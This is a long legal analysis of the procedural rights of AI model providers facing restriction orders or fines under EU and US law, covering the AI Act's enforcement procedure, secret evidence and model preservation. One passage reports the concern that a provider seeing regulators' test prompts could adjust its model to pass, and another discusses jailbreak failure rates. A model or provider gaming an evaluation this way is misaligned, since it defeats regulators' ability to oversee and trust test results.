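| First review | Same department, no deadline | Same authority | Same authority | Court | Same department, within five days |
| Court review | Constitutional claims and extreme errors only | Ordinary court | Ordinary court | Court annulled the fine | D.C. Circuit |
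| Conditions for lifting | Agreed privately | Published after 12 days | None announced | Does not apply | None required |
| Duration | 18 days | Four weeks | No end date announced | Suspended after three months, annulled after about 15 | No limit |

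## What must the EU do before it restricts a model or fines its provider?

Under Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has the same legal force as the EU treaties, every person, including companies, even foreign ones, has the right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would affect them adversely. In the United States, by contrast, a provider can claim a hearing only if it stands to lose something the Constitution protects. Article 41 also gives those affected access to their file, as far as confidentiality and business secrecy allow, and requires the institution to give reasons for its decision. It binds only the EU's own institutions, but national authorities that enforce EU law must respect similar rights, because the EU's courts treat them as general principles of law.

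If a company was denied a hearing, the EU courts annul the decision only if a hearing could have changed the outcome, though the company need not prove that it would have. This puts EU law somewhere between *Hesai*, in which the D.C. Circuit refused to guess what the company's response might have changed, and *Al Haramain*, in which the Treasury's designation survived because the judges were sure the result would have been the same.

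### A security listing without reasons

In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda and the Taliban. The EU froze his assets within days, and nobody showed him the evidence.

In *Kadi and Al Barakaat International Foundation v Council and Commission* (2008), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled the freeze as it applied to Kadi. The judges accepted that the EU could freeze money without warning, since an owner who expects a freeze will move the money. But the EU had to give Kadi its grounds at the time or as soon as possible afterwards, and almost seven years later it still had not. Without the grounds, he could not defend himself and no court could tell whether the freeze was lawful. The EU had to meet these requirements even when carrying out a UN decision.

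The judges left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. The Commission, the EU's executive, sent Kadi a summary of the reasons, considered his reply and listed him again. He sued again, and in 2013 the Court of Justice ruled for him because the EU had not produced evidence to support its reasons. By then the UN had removed him from its list. The Commission did not change its mind after hearing Kadi, but the procedure led it to give reasons that judges could check.

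In 2011, in a case about the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, the Court of Justice limited when the EU can use the need for surprise to justify acting without a hearing. The EU may freeze a group's assets for the first time without warning, so that the group can't move them first. Once they are frozen, that reason no longer applies, and the EU must normally show the group any new evidence and hear it before deciding to keep it on the sanctions list.

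### National orders against AI systems

The EU's main law on AI, the AI Act, has separate procedures for models and systems. A general-purpose AI model is a trained model that can do many kinds of task, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. An AI system is the product that people use, for example a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Each member state has a market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale there, and for most AI systems this is the authority that acts first. Articles 79 and 81 set out the procedure:

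1. If the authority has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it evaluates whether the system complies with the Act.
2. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which may not exceed 15 working days. Before making the order it must normally hear the company.
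3. If the company does not do enough, the authority restricts or bans the system in its own country. It notifies the Commission and the other member states, and passes on the company's arguments.
4. The others have three months to object, or 30 days if the system does something the Act prohibits outright, such as manipulating people in harmful ways. If nobody objects, the law treats the measure as justified.
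5. If somebody objects, the Commission consults the authority and the company. It must decide within six months of the notification, or 60 days for a prohibited practice.
6. If the Commission approves the measure, the other member states must take suitable steps too. If it does not, the first country must lift the measure.

The company normally has at least ten working days to respond before the authority orders a correction. If the authority allows the full 15 working days for that correction, at least five weeks pass between its first letter and a national ban. The ban can last almost six months before the Commission rules on it, and only a member state or the Commission can start that review, by objecting to the ban. If no other government cares about the product, a small country's mistaken ban may therefore go unexamined unless the company goes to a national court.

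Authorities will have few such orders to make at first. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then, authorities will mostly enforce the prohibitions and the transparency rules.

### When one company makes both the model and the product

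The Omnibus left Articles 79 and 81 unchanged but moved many of the best-known products from national authorities to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on models. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It would handle a case against ChatGPT, while a German authority would handle one against a German start-up's recruiting tool, even if both ran on the same OpenAI model. National authorities still oversee some sensitive uses, such as those in critical infrastructure and the courts. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, these powers have applied since August 2, 2026.

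Before the AI Office decides that a company has broken the rules, it must send the company preliminary findings that explain what measures it is considering. The company can see the file under negotiated terms and can offer commitments, which the AI Office may make binding instead of deciding the case. To force a company to comply, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily income or turnover. It must publish its decisions, including the company's name and any penalty.

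### What the Commission owes before it restricts a model

Only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information under Article 91 and test a model under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that the tests have revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the Act calls this a request, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores it. The Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before making a request, but does not have to.

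The right to be heard comes from a law about ordinary products. Article 94 of the AI Act gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, which governs checks on goods such as toys and electrical appliances. Article 18 works as follows:

- The authority must state the exact grounds for any measure, decision or order.
- It must send the decision to the company without delay and explain what remedies are available and by when.
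- It must give the company an opportunity to be heard beforehand, with an appropriate period of at least ten working days.
- If urgent reasons of health, safety or another public interest covered by the law make this impossible, the authority may act first. It must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision.

Under these rules, the Commerce Department would have had to give Anthropic its exact grounds for the Fable 5 order and hear the company soon afterwards. But Article 18 sets no fixed deadline for the later hearing or the review, so a provider would have to argue about what "promptly" means while its model was off the market. American food law sets a two-day deadline for the hearing.

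Withdrawal also carries fewer procedural safeguards than a fine. The ten working days allowed before withdrawal give a provider two weeks to respond, whereas a provider facing a fine gets at least three. The detailed rules on access to the file apply only to fines, so a provider facing withdrawal must rely on its general right under Article 41 of the Charter to see the Commission's evidence. The same imbalance exists in American export law and in Italy's treatment of OpenAI.

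### The procedure for fines

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can do this only if the provider intentionally or negligently broke the rules for models, withheld or falsified information, refused access for testing, or failed to carry out a measure under Article 93. The €15 million limit applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million, so the Commission could fine a provider with a turnover of €50 million up to 30 per cent of it. Any fine must be proportionate, but the Act does not reduce the maximum for small model providers, as it does for small companies that break the rules on AI systems.

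Before it restricts a model or fines its provider, the European Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response. The Commission published draft rules for this procedure in March 2026 and allowed four weeks for comments. It adopted the final version, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), on July 20. The regulation entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which reproduces the text. Enforcement began that month for newer models. Providers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026).

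A provider gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can ask for more time before the deadline. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The draft had offered only 14 days. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, asked for four weeks, or two months in complex cases, in its response, *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), and noted that EU competition law sets similar periods.

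The provider's answer may not exceed 50 pages, but each page may hold 4,700 characters, which allows nearly 40,000 words. Annexes that only supply evidence do not count. The three-week deadline is more likely to be a problem than the page limit, especially if engineers have to repeat the Commission's tests.

The provider can answer only in writing. BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wanted a right to an oral hearing and an independent official to settle procedural disputes, as in competition cases, but the Commission added neither. Written answers may be enough for test results and logs, as they were for medical reports in *Mathews*, but the Commission also has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. That may depend on what a safety team knew when the company released a model, and the team's members may need to answer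 questions in person.

The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the period starts when it stops. Each step in the investigation, such as a request for documents, restarts the five years, but the total may not exceed ten unless a court case is pending. Once the decision is final, the Commission has another five years to collect the fine. These limits prevent the Commission from threatening a company with a fine indefinitely, but they are of little help to a company whose model will be obsolete within a year or two.

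### Lawyers who may not tell their client what they read

A provider can see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. It then gets every document mentioned in those findings, with business secrets and other confidential passages removed. The rest of the file may contain complaints from customers or documents from rival developers, so the Commission shows the unredacted versions only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts. These people must not be employed by the provider or pass on what they read. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them, and it does not disclose its own internal documents.

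Competition authorities use similar arrangements, which let someone on the provider's side check the evidence without revealing a competitor's secrets to the provider. But the people who best understand an AI model usually work for the company that trained it. An outside expert may see that a test gave a strange result but not know that the model had a temporary fault that week, and she cannot ask the engineer who does. Within a week of getting access, the outside team can ask the Commission to give the provider a redacted version of the evidence or to admit more experts. The Commission grants these requests only if the provider could not properly defend itself otherwise.

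CCIA Europe worried that its members' secrets could end up in files that other companies' lawyers read. If the Commission thinks it can disclose something that a company calls confidential, the company has one week to object. The Commission can overrule the objection if it gives reasons, but it must then wait at least another week before disclosure, which gives the company time to ask a court to intervene. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to be able to extend the deadline for objecting when it disputes the confidentiality of many documents at once.

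### Tests that the provider cannot watch

When the Commission tests a model, it may demand the source code, the weights, the servers that host the model, and the same access as the provider's own employees. It may also order the provider to switch off any logging that could record what the testers do, but only as far as necessary to protect the test's integrity and confidentiality.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, supported this power in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), because a provider that sees the testers' questions could adjust the model to pass. Uuk also wanted the Commission to have access to versions of a model without its safeguards, because tests on the finished product may miss what the underlying model can do.

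BSA replied that Article 92 of the AI Act does not mention logging, and that without a log the provider cannot check whether testers used its weights and code only for the stated purpose. CCIA Europe added that the Act requires providers of the most powerful models to keep them secure, which is hard without a record of who has accessed the system. If someone stole the weights during the tests, the provider might be unable to show where the leak began.

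The missing log also weakens the provider's right to be heard. Suppose the Commission finds that a model helped a tester plan a cyberattack in 12 of 100 attempts. The provider would want to know what the tester typed and whether the other 88 attempts used the same wording. If it had to turn off its own log, only the testers could have a record of this. The Implementing Regulation does not require them to keep one. If they do, but the preliminary findings don't mention it, the provider may have to argue that the record is not an internal document in order to see it. The Commission could solve most of this with a sealed log that records everything but that the provider cannot open until the tests are over. BSA proposed a similar solution, in which both sides agree on a logging method beforehand.

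PPC Land reported another complaint, from the Dutch business association AI & Partners, that a provider cannot contest the terms of access before it has to comply. The ten working days in Article 18 may give providers that chance, because they apply to "any measure, decision or order", and a demand for access is a decision. The Implementing Regulation does not specify whether they apply here. A provider can also sue in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

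The Commission may use outside experts for these tests. It must consider their ties to AI companies, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months. Uuk noted that the EU's medicines regulator excludes experts whom drug companies have employed within the past three years, but he suggested admitting people straight from AI companies until August 2028 because so few others can do the work. A provider may object to an expert, as CCIA Europe had requested, but the Commission may dismiss the expert for bias only if the provider proves it "manifestly and unequivocally".

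### Orders made on a first view of the evidence

The most disputed provision is Article 5(3) of the Implementing Regulation. It lets the Commission order interim measures against a provider, and even keep its model off the market, before opening proceedings for a fine. The Commission must make a prima facie finding, meaning that the provider appears on a first view of the evidence to have broken the Act, and the matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

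The AI Act authorises the Commission to write detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards for proceedings that may end in a fine. CCIA Europe argued that the Commission had gone beyond this by giving itself a new power to ban a model before such proceedings begin. It also objected that the draft contained no right to be heard, that a ban would affect every product built on the model, and that a ban might be unworkable for open models. The Commission kept the provision despite these objections. Uuk wanted the provision to also cover the time after proceedings open, because investigations can be long and a danger may appear late.

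The provision is easiest to defend if it is read as a faster way to make a request under Article 93. The AI Act already lets the Commission demand a model's withdrawal, and Article 18 lets it act before a hearing in an emergency. The Commission would then have no new power to ban models, and it would have to hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards, even though Article 5(3) does not mention a hearing. This reading would also address much of Uuk's concern, because nothing in Article 93 stops the Commission from acting after proceedings have opened. If the Commission claims a separate power, it will have trouble enforcing it, because Article 101's list of conduct that can lead to a fine does not mention interim measures.

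The lack of an end date is harder to defend. In competition cases the Commission must set a period for an interim measure and hear the company beforehand. Article 5(3) has no such limit, and it does not require the Commission to open proceedings after making the order. A provider could face a temporary ban without ever getting the preliminary findings and file it would receive if the Commission sought to fine it. It could ask the General Court, the EU's lower court, to suspend the ban, but it would have to prove serious and irreparable harm. An expiry date of perhaps 30 days, which the Commission could renew with reasons after hearing the provider, would prevent this without reducing safety much.

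### What changed after the consultation

The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) called the draft well-structured. *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), by the law firm CMS, was more cautious. It contrasted the draft's broad powers of access with its tightly controlled rights of defence, and advised providers to prepare early. The Commission changed several details of the draft but kept its main powers.

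| Issue | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 | What respondents wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days | CCIA Europe: four weeks to two months |
| Logs of the Commission's access | Provider may have to "disable and remove" them | Provider may have to disable them | Uuk: keep the power; BSA and CCIA Europe: drop it |
| Objections to an expert | No procedure | Provider may object in writing | CCIA Europe: a formal right to object |
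| Experts' interests | No declaration | Declaration required | Uuk: publish the declarations |
| Reopening a closed case | At any time | By decision, with examples of valid grounds | CCIA Europe: only for significant new evidence |
| Interim measures | Before proceedings open | The same | CCIA Europe: none; Uuk: at any time |
| Oral hearing | None | None | BSA: on request |

Uuk's proposal to keep complainants' names confidential also failed. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the Commission about its provider, but they may fear that the provider will cut off their access. Uuk also asked the Commission to publish summaries of its tests, but the Implementing Regulation does not require this. As a result, the public may learn more about a case against a chatbot than about a case against the model it runs on.

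The rules on daily penalties for model providers are also incomplete. Uuk pointed out that both the AI Act and the draft mention these penalties without giving the grounds for them or a maximum, and the final text is no clearer. A provider could reasonably question the legal basis for a daily penalty.

### An invented case, from first request to fine

Norda, an imaginary company with an annual turnover of €2 billion, released a powerful general-purpose model in October 2026. A customer complains to the Commission that the model's safeguards against cyberattacks are easy to get around. The minimum periods for Norda's answers in this timetable come from the law, and the rest of the timing is a guess.

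| Date | What happens | What Norda can do |
|---|---|---|
| January 11, 2027 | The Commission requests test records by February 8 | Answer, or ask for more time |
| March 1 | The Commission finds the answer insufficient, demands access from March 15 and appoints two experts | Object to an expert; challenge the decision in court |
| March 15 to May 7 | The experts test the model with Norda's logging switched off | Wait |
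| May 24 | The Commission says that it intends to demand stronger safeguards, and gives its grounds | Answer by June 7, after ten working days |
| June 21 | The Commission formally demands the safeguards by July 19 | Sue by August 31 |
| September 6 | Norda has made only some of the changes, so the Commission opens proceedings | Finish the changes |
| October 4 | The Commission sends preliminary findings | Request the file; answer by October 25 or ask for more time |
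| November 15 | Norda sends its answer, after getting an extra three weeks | Nothing further |
| January 31, 2028 | The Commission imposes a fine of up to €60 million | Sue by April 10 |

The fine comes after more than a year, but the two minimum periods for Norda to respond take up only five weeks of that. Gathering evidence, testing the model and reaching a decision take most of the time, so abolishing the hearings would speed up the case very little. If Norda challenges the fine in court, the General Court can cancel, reduce or increase it.

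This sequence would be too slow in an emergency. Suppose that on April 30 the experts find that the model can guide an ordinary user through an attack on a hospital's computers. On the normal timetable, the Commission would not demand stronger safeguards until June 21, 52 days later. It could instead order Norda on April 30 to stop offering the model, or only the coding tools that make the attack possible, and hear the company the following week. Norda might then show that the attack worked only against an outdated system that no hospital still uses, or repair the safeguard before the dispute was resolved.

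## What must be recorded, and what if the evidence is secret?

Norda, the imaginary company, could show that the attack worked only on an outdated system if the Commission's experts had written down which system they attacked. A court reviewing the order would need the same record. In disputes about company shares, a motorway and car safety, judges in the United States worked out what an authority has to record.

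### Reasons given at the time

In *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of managers who had bought shares in their company while reorganising it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, refused to let them exchange those shares for shares in the new company. The SEC found no fraud, but relied on what it took to be the courts' existing rules for people in positions of trust. Justice Frankfurter found that those rules did not support the refusal. The SEC then argued that its experience with reorganisations justified it. Frankfurter would not consider this argument, because the SEC had not relied on that experience when it made the order.

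*Chenery* therefore forbids the government to defend an order in court with reasons that the agency did not give when it acted. Courts are more lenient with Congress and with lower courts. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) points out that courts regularly uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and that a higher court can uphold a lower court's judgment despite its bad reasoning. An agency, however, has only the power that Congress delegated to particular officials, and those officials never applied their own judgment to a reason that a lawyer thought of a year later.

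The SEC reconsidered, wrote new reasons and reached the same result, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1947. Justice Jackson protested that the Court was approving the identical order it had just rejected. The next case turned out differently, which suggests the rule is more than the formality it seems here.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) concerned a plan to run a motorway through a park in Memphis. Federal law barred the Secretary of Transportation from funding such a road if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative. He approved the route without explaining why there was none. When residents sued, the government submitted sworn statements written for the lawsuit, and the lower courts relied on them. The Supreme Court called these statements "post hoc" rationalizations and sent the case back for review based on the documents the Secretary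 had when he made his decision. The government then had to examine the alternatives properly. In 1973 the Secretary refused to approve the route, and the road through the park was never built.

*Overton Park* also gives officials a selfish reason to record their findings when they make a decision. If they don't, a judge may make them testify about how they decided, whereas the other side normally needs strong evidence of bad faith before it can question officials who did.

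In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency may not ignore an important aspect of a problem or give an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. The Reagan administration had cancelled a rule that new cars must have either airbags or automatic seat belts. It explained that nearly all carmakers would choose detachable belts, and that many passengers would detach them. The Court found this inadequate because officials had not considered simply requiring airbags. An authority makes the same mistake if it withdraws an entire AI model because of one dangerous tool without discussing whether to switch off only that tool.

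These rules do not require long documents. In *Chenery*, the Supreme Court said that an agency need not explain itself "with artistic refinement". The rules also have gaps. The Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the President's own decisions, and its exemption for export controls largely excluded the June letter about Fable 5 from the Act's requirements.

### What a usable record contains

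For a restriction order on an AI model, a record that a provider could answer and a judge could check would contain the following.

| Item | What the authority writes down | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, and the version of its safeguards | The provider tests a different model |
| Access | Public product or special access; tools switched on; hidden instructions to the model | Nobody can tell whether ordinary users face the danger |
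| Prompts and settings | Every prompt, including those that failed, and how much randomness the testers allowed | Nobody can repeat the test |
| Results | Full outputs, number of attempts, and how the testers defined success | One alarming answer looks typical |
| Comparison | The same test on similar models | The order may single out one provider for a common flaw |
| Incidents | Logs with times, and how officials linked the harm to the model | The model gets the blame for an attacker's own skill |
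| Alternatives | Milder measures considered, and why they would not work | A court cannot tell whether the order goes too far |
| Provider's answer | The answer, and a response to its main points | The hearing may have been for show |
| Decision | Who decided, when and under what legal power | The author of the accusation may also have judged it |

The Department of War's four-page memorandum on Anthropic contained little of this.

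The rows on prompts and results need more care than they would for a drug or a car part. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one attempt and a dangerous answer on the next. If a model's safeguards fail in 1 per cent of attempts, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n attempts is 1 − 0.99^n. Officials who try 100 times have a 63 per cent chance of finding a failure, while a provider that repeats the prompt ten times has a 10 per cent chance. The two could therefore honestly disagree about whether the jailbreak works. The provider would need about 300 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of reproducing the failure, and it would not know this unless officials had told it how often they tried.

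Comparisons between models are easy to misread for the same reason. If one model gives way in 12 of 100 attempts and another in 7 of 100, the two may still be equally weak. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between equally weak models about one time in four. An authority would need more attempts, or another reason, to justify restricting only the first model.

Providers also change their safeguards without changing a product's name, so a test from June may be impossible to repeat in July. The authority's record may then be the only evidence of what happened, especially if the provider had to switch off its own logs during the test, as the European Commission may require.

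An authority in a hurry can't write all of this before it acts. But it can save the prompts and outputs automatically, and an official can write a page the same day on the danger, the legal power used and the milder measures rejected. The comparison with other models and the response to the provider can follow within days, before the authority decides whether to keep the order in force.

### Evidence the provider may not see

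Some of the record may be secret, for example because it comes from an informant or an intercepted message, or because it is a test that a provider could train its next model to pass. Under Trump's order of June 2, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The law firm Cooley's note *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the EU's published criteria. Senator Ted Budd wrote in *CAISI Letter* (2026) that the director also decides when to share the assessments with developers. He was worried by reports that the administration had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its own test findings.

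The least harmful way to protect a secret is to give the provider an unclassified summary. An authority could tell a provider that its model wrote working code for breaking into hospital software in 12 of 100 attempts, with the coding tool switched on, without revealing the prompts or who found them. For a secret test, it could disclose the score and some questions it no longer uses. In *Al Haramain*, the court faulted the Treasury for not pursuing a summary or access for a lawyer with a security clearance.

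If a summary of the evidence would be too vague for the company to answer, the authority can show the evidence to the company's outside lawyers, who promise not to pass it on, as the EU does with competitors' secrets. The drawback, as in the EU, is that the lawyers cannot ask the company's engineers about it. But some AI companies have employees with security clearances for government work. The Department of War had itself cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work, so it may have been able to show classified evidence to someone there who understood the model. This would not work if the authority suspected the cleared employees.

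American judges sometimes read secret evidence that the other side can't see, for example when they review terrorist listings. A judge can then catch an authority that has no evidence at all, but because she hears from only one side, she will find it much harder to spot flaws in evidence that looks convincing. If the evidence is a page of attack code, she probably can't tell whether it would run.

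Britain tried to solve this problem with special advocates. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist whom Britain wanted to deport as a security risk, had had no effective way to challenge the secret case against him. Parliament responded in 1997 with a procedure that it later extended to most civil lawsuits:

1. The government gives the court and a special advocate, a lawyer with a security clearance, all the evidence it relies on. The other party gets only the open part.
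2. The advocate can talk to that party freely until she sees the secret part. After that she normally needs the court's permission.
3. In a closed hearing, she argues that the government could safely disclose more, and challenges whatever stays secret.
4. The court gives an open judgment and, if necessary, a closed one that the party never sees.

A special advocate in an AI case would need help from an engineer with a security clearance. The advocate might still help a good deal, because governments tend to overstate how much they must keep secret. In 2009 the British Treasury cut off Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, from the British financial market. At the Treasury's request, the UK Supreme Court held a secret session in 2013, the first in its history, to consider the closed part of an earlier judgment. Lord Neuberger, the court's president, reported that nothing in the closed part could have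 affected the court's reasoning. The bank won, partly because the Treasury had not given it a chance to make its case before acting.

The objection to all these arrangements is that a party cannot answer evidence it cannot see. An innocent explanation often depends on a fact that only the accused party knows. Suppose the secret evidence is a report that a model sent hospital data to an unknown server abroad. The provider's engineer might recognise the server as the hospital's own backup, but the judge and the special advocate would have no reason to suspect this. In 2009 Britain's highest court accepted the objection for terrorism suspects under control orders, which restricted their movements and contacts. It held that the suspects must be told enough about the allegations to give their special advocate effective instructions, however strong the secret evidence was. Two years later, the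 UK Supreme Court required less disclosure for an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance, because he stood to lose his job rather than his liberty. An AI provider's position looks closer to the officer's than to the suspects'.

The best reply comes from the second *Kadi* judgment, in 2013. The Court of Justice let the EU keep some evidence from Kadi, but withholding it could weaken the EU's case. The EU's reasons for listing him had to be specific enough for him to answer, and if he disputed them, the EU had to produce evidence for at least one reason that could justify the listing. If the EU claimed secrecy, the judges would read the evidence and decide whether secrecy was justified. If it wasn't, and the EU still refused to disclose the evidence, they would ignore that evidence. If secrecy was justified, they would look for a substitute such as a summary, and could give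 the evidence less weight because Kadi had been unable to answer it.

This worked well in Kadi's own case. One accusation was that he had owned firms in Albania that passed money to extremists. Nobody had told him which firms, so the judges found it too vague to answer. Another was that he had hired a particular man to run a charity's European offices in 1992. He answered that one, and the Commission had no evidence to rebut him.

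The reply does not fully meet the objection. A judge who gives secret evidence less weight is guessing how the other side would have answered it, and she might discount it too much or too little. The approach is still fairer than ignoring the problem, because the authority controls the secret and can choose to disclose more. The problem should also arise less often with AI models than with terrorism, because an authority can usually tell the provider about a security flaw in confidence.

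### The lawsuit over secret review rules

Outsiders cannot use what an authority tells a provider in confidence to check whether it treats companies alike. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. On August 7, 2026, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes authoritarian government, used the Act to request the rules under which the White House reviews AI models before release. An official had said this voluntary framework was complete, but according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the administration planned to show it only to participating companies.

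The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days. On September 1, Protect Democracy sued the office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau in Washington. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group asked for the framework's text, participants, terms and legal authority, but not for classified tests or thresholds. It argued that companies excluded from early access to new models "cannot know why", and that courts cannot review acts they cannot identify. It also wanted a quick answer because each new model brings decisions under rules that outsiders cannot read.

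On October 30 the government refused to release anything. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a blog post about the government's letter, officials had found 30 records:

| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; confidential advice within government |
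| A draft executive order from May, which the government cites for its legal authority | 7 | Confidential advice within government |
| 28 messages to AI companies about "trusted partners" who may use a model early | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by November 6. If a judge decides the dispute, the judge will consider it afresh. The agency must justify its secrecy, and courts read the exemptions narrowly, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in another case. However, judges often defer to officials about national security.

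The government's case for withholding the 28 messages is its strongest. It says it drew the lists of partners from the AI companies' confidential customer lists, and an attacker might want to know which organisations have early access to a powerful model. Withholding the framework is harder to justify, because the national security exemption covers only properly classified information. According to Protect Democracy, a White House official acknowledged in August that the framework was unclassified, but said that this did not oblige the government to "broadcast" it. The government may have classified it afterwards, which its rules allow in some circumstances, or the official may have been imprecise. Even if the framework is classified, a judge could ask whether disclosing some of its seven pages, such as how a developer can object to a decision, would help an enemy.

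### Keeping the model until the case is over

A good record helps little if the model no longer exists when the court rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, has obtained several agreements to delete models. In 2021 Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, agreed to delete face recognition models built from its users' photos. In 2022 the company behind Weight Watchers agreed to delete algorithms built on data that the FTC said it had collected from children without their parents' consent. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, accepted a similar duty in 2023 after the FTC accused it of using face recognition that wrongly marked customers as likely shoplifters.

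The FTC's reason is that a company should not profit from data it had no right to use. Deleting only the photos would leave the company with the product it built from them. The companies all settled and gave up their right to appeal, so no court had to deal with a provider that won its case after destroying its model. If an authority forced a provider to delete its model, a successful appeal could not bring the model back, and the provider would also have lost its best evidence, as with the Chicago poultry.

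The order can easily avoid this by immediately banning all use of the model but postponing deletion until the time for appeals has run out. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Retraining it could cost many millions of dollars and would not produce exactly the same model. If the authority does not trust the provider, a third party can keep an encrypted copy offline. Thieves might still steal that copy, so the authority could argue for immediate deletion of an extremely dangerous model. It would have to explain why one encrypted offline copy was too risky when the same files had until then been on the provider's servers.

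Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same system with different safeguards, so a court that wanted to know how Fable behaved would need its safeguards, its settings and the logs of the disputed incidents as well as its weights. Logs are the hardest to keep because they contain users' conversations. In May 2025 a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others. OpenAI objected that this overrode its users' choice to delete them. Its duty to keep new conversations ended that September. A narrower order, limited to logs of the suspected failure and open only to the court's experts, would do less harm to people who have nothing to do with the dispute.

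Officials and their contractors need to keep their records too. On November 23, 2026, Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the Pentagon to preserve the records of Project Meridian, an advisory panel on military technology that watchdog groups accuse of meeting in secret. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had already promised to keep them, but Jackson was not satisfied because the contractor running the project had not disclosed its own rules for keeping documents. An outside laboratory that tests AI models for an authority could cause the same problem. A provider can't count on getting such an order early, though. In October another Washington judge refused to order the Justice Department to preserve its files on John Brennan, a former CIA director who expects criminal charges. She found his arguments too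 speculative, according to the Associated Press' *Justice Department doesn't have to save records from inquiries into ex-CIA boss* (2026). A provider that has heard only rumours of a restriction would probably get the same answer. The duty to keep test records therefore has to come from a statute or the authority's own rules, and apply from the first test.

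## How did procedure come to limit the benevolent treatment of children in court?

Until 1967, juvenile courts in many American states could send a child away for years without telling him he could have a lawyer. Many judges and reformers thought this was fair because they believed the court was looking after the child. Officials who restrict an AI system sometimes make a similar claim, that they are only correcting a danger and not punishing anyone. The Supreme Court's juvenile cases tested whether an authority that means well can provide fewer procedural safeguards.

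### A right to custody instead of liberty

*Parens patriae*, Latin for "parent of the country", is the state's claimed power to act as guardian of people who cannot protect themselves. English courts used it to look after children's property and upbringing, but not in criminal cases, where a child over seven was tried like an adult and, in theory, faced the same punishment.

In 1839 Pennsylvania's highest court applied the idea in a new way. Mary Ann Crouse's mother had sent her to a house of refuge for badly behaved children, and her father went to court to get her out. The judges refused to release her, reasoning that the house reformed children and did not punish them.

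Illinois passed its juvenile court law in 1899, and every other state eventually followed. The reformers behind these courts had seen judges give children long sentences and put them in jail with hardened criminals. They wanted a judge to find out why a child had gone wrong and what would help, instead of asking whether he was guilty. Their legal argument went roughly like this:

1. A child has a right to custody, not to liberty. Somebody always decides where he lives and whether he goes to school.
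2. His parents normally do this. If he is delinquent, they have failed, and the state may take over.
3. The state therefore takes nothing from him. It only replaces one guardian with another.
4. A proceeding that takes nothing away is civil, so the safeguards of a criminal trial do not apply.

In modern terms, the reformers were denying that the child had a protected interest. The third step is hard to believe if the new guardian is a locked institution. The second step is flawed in a less obvious way, because it assumes the child did what someone accused him of.

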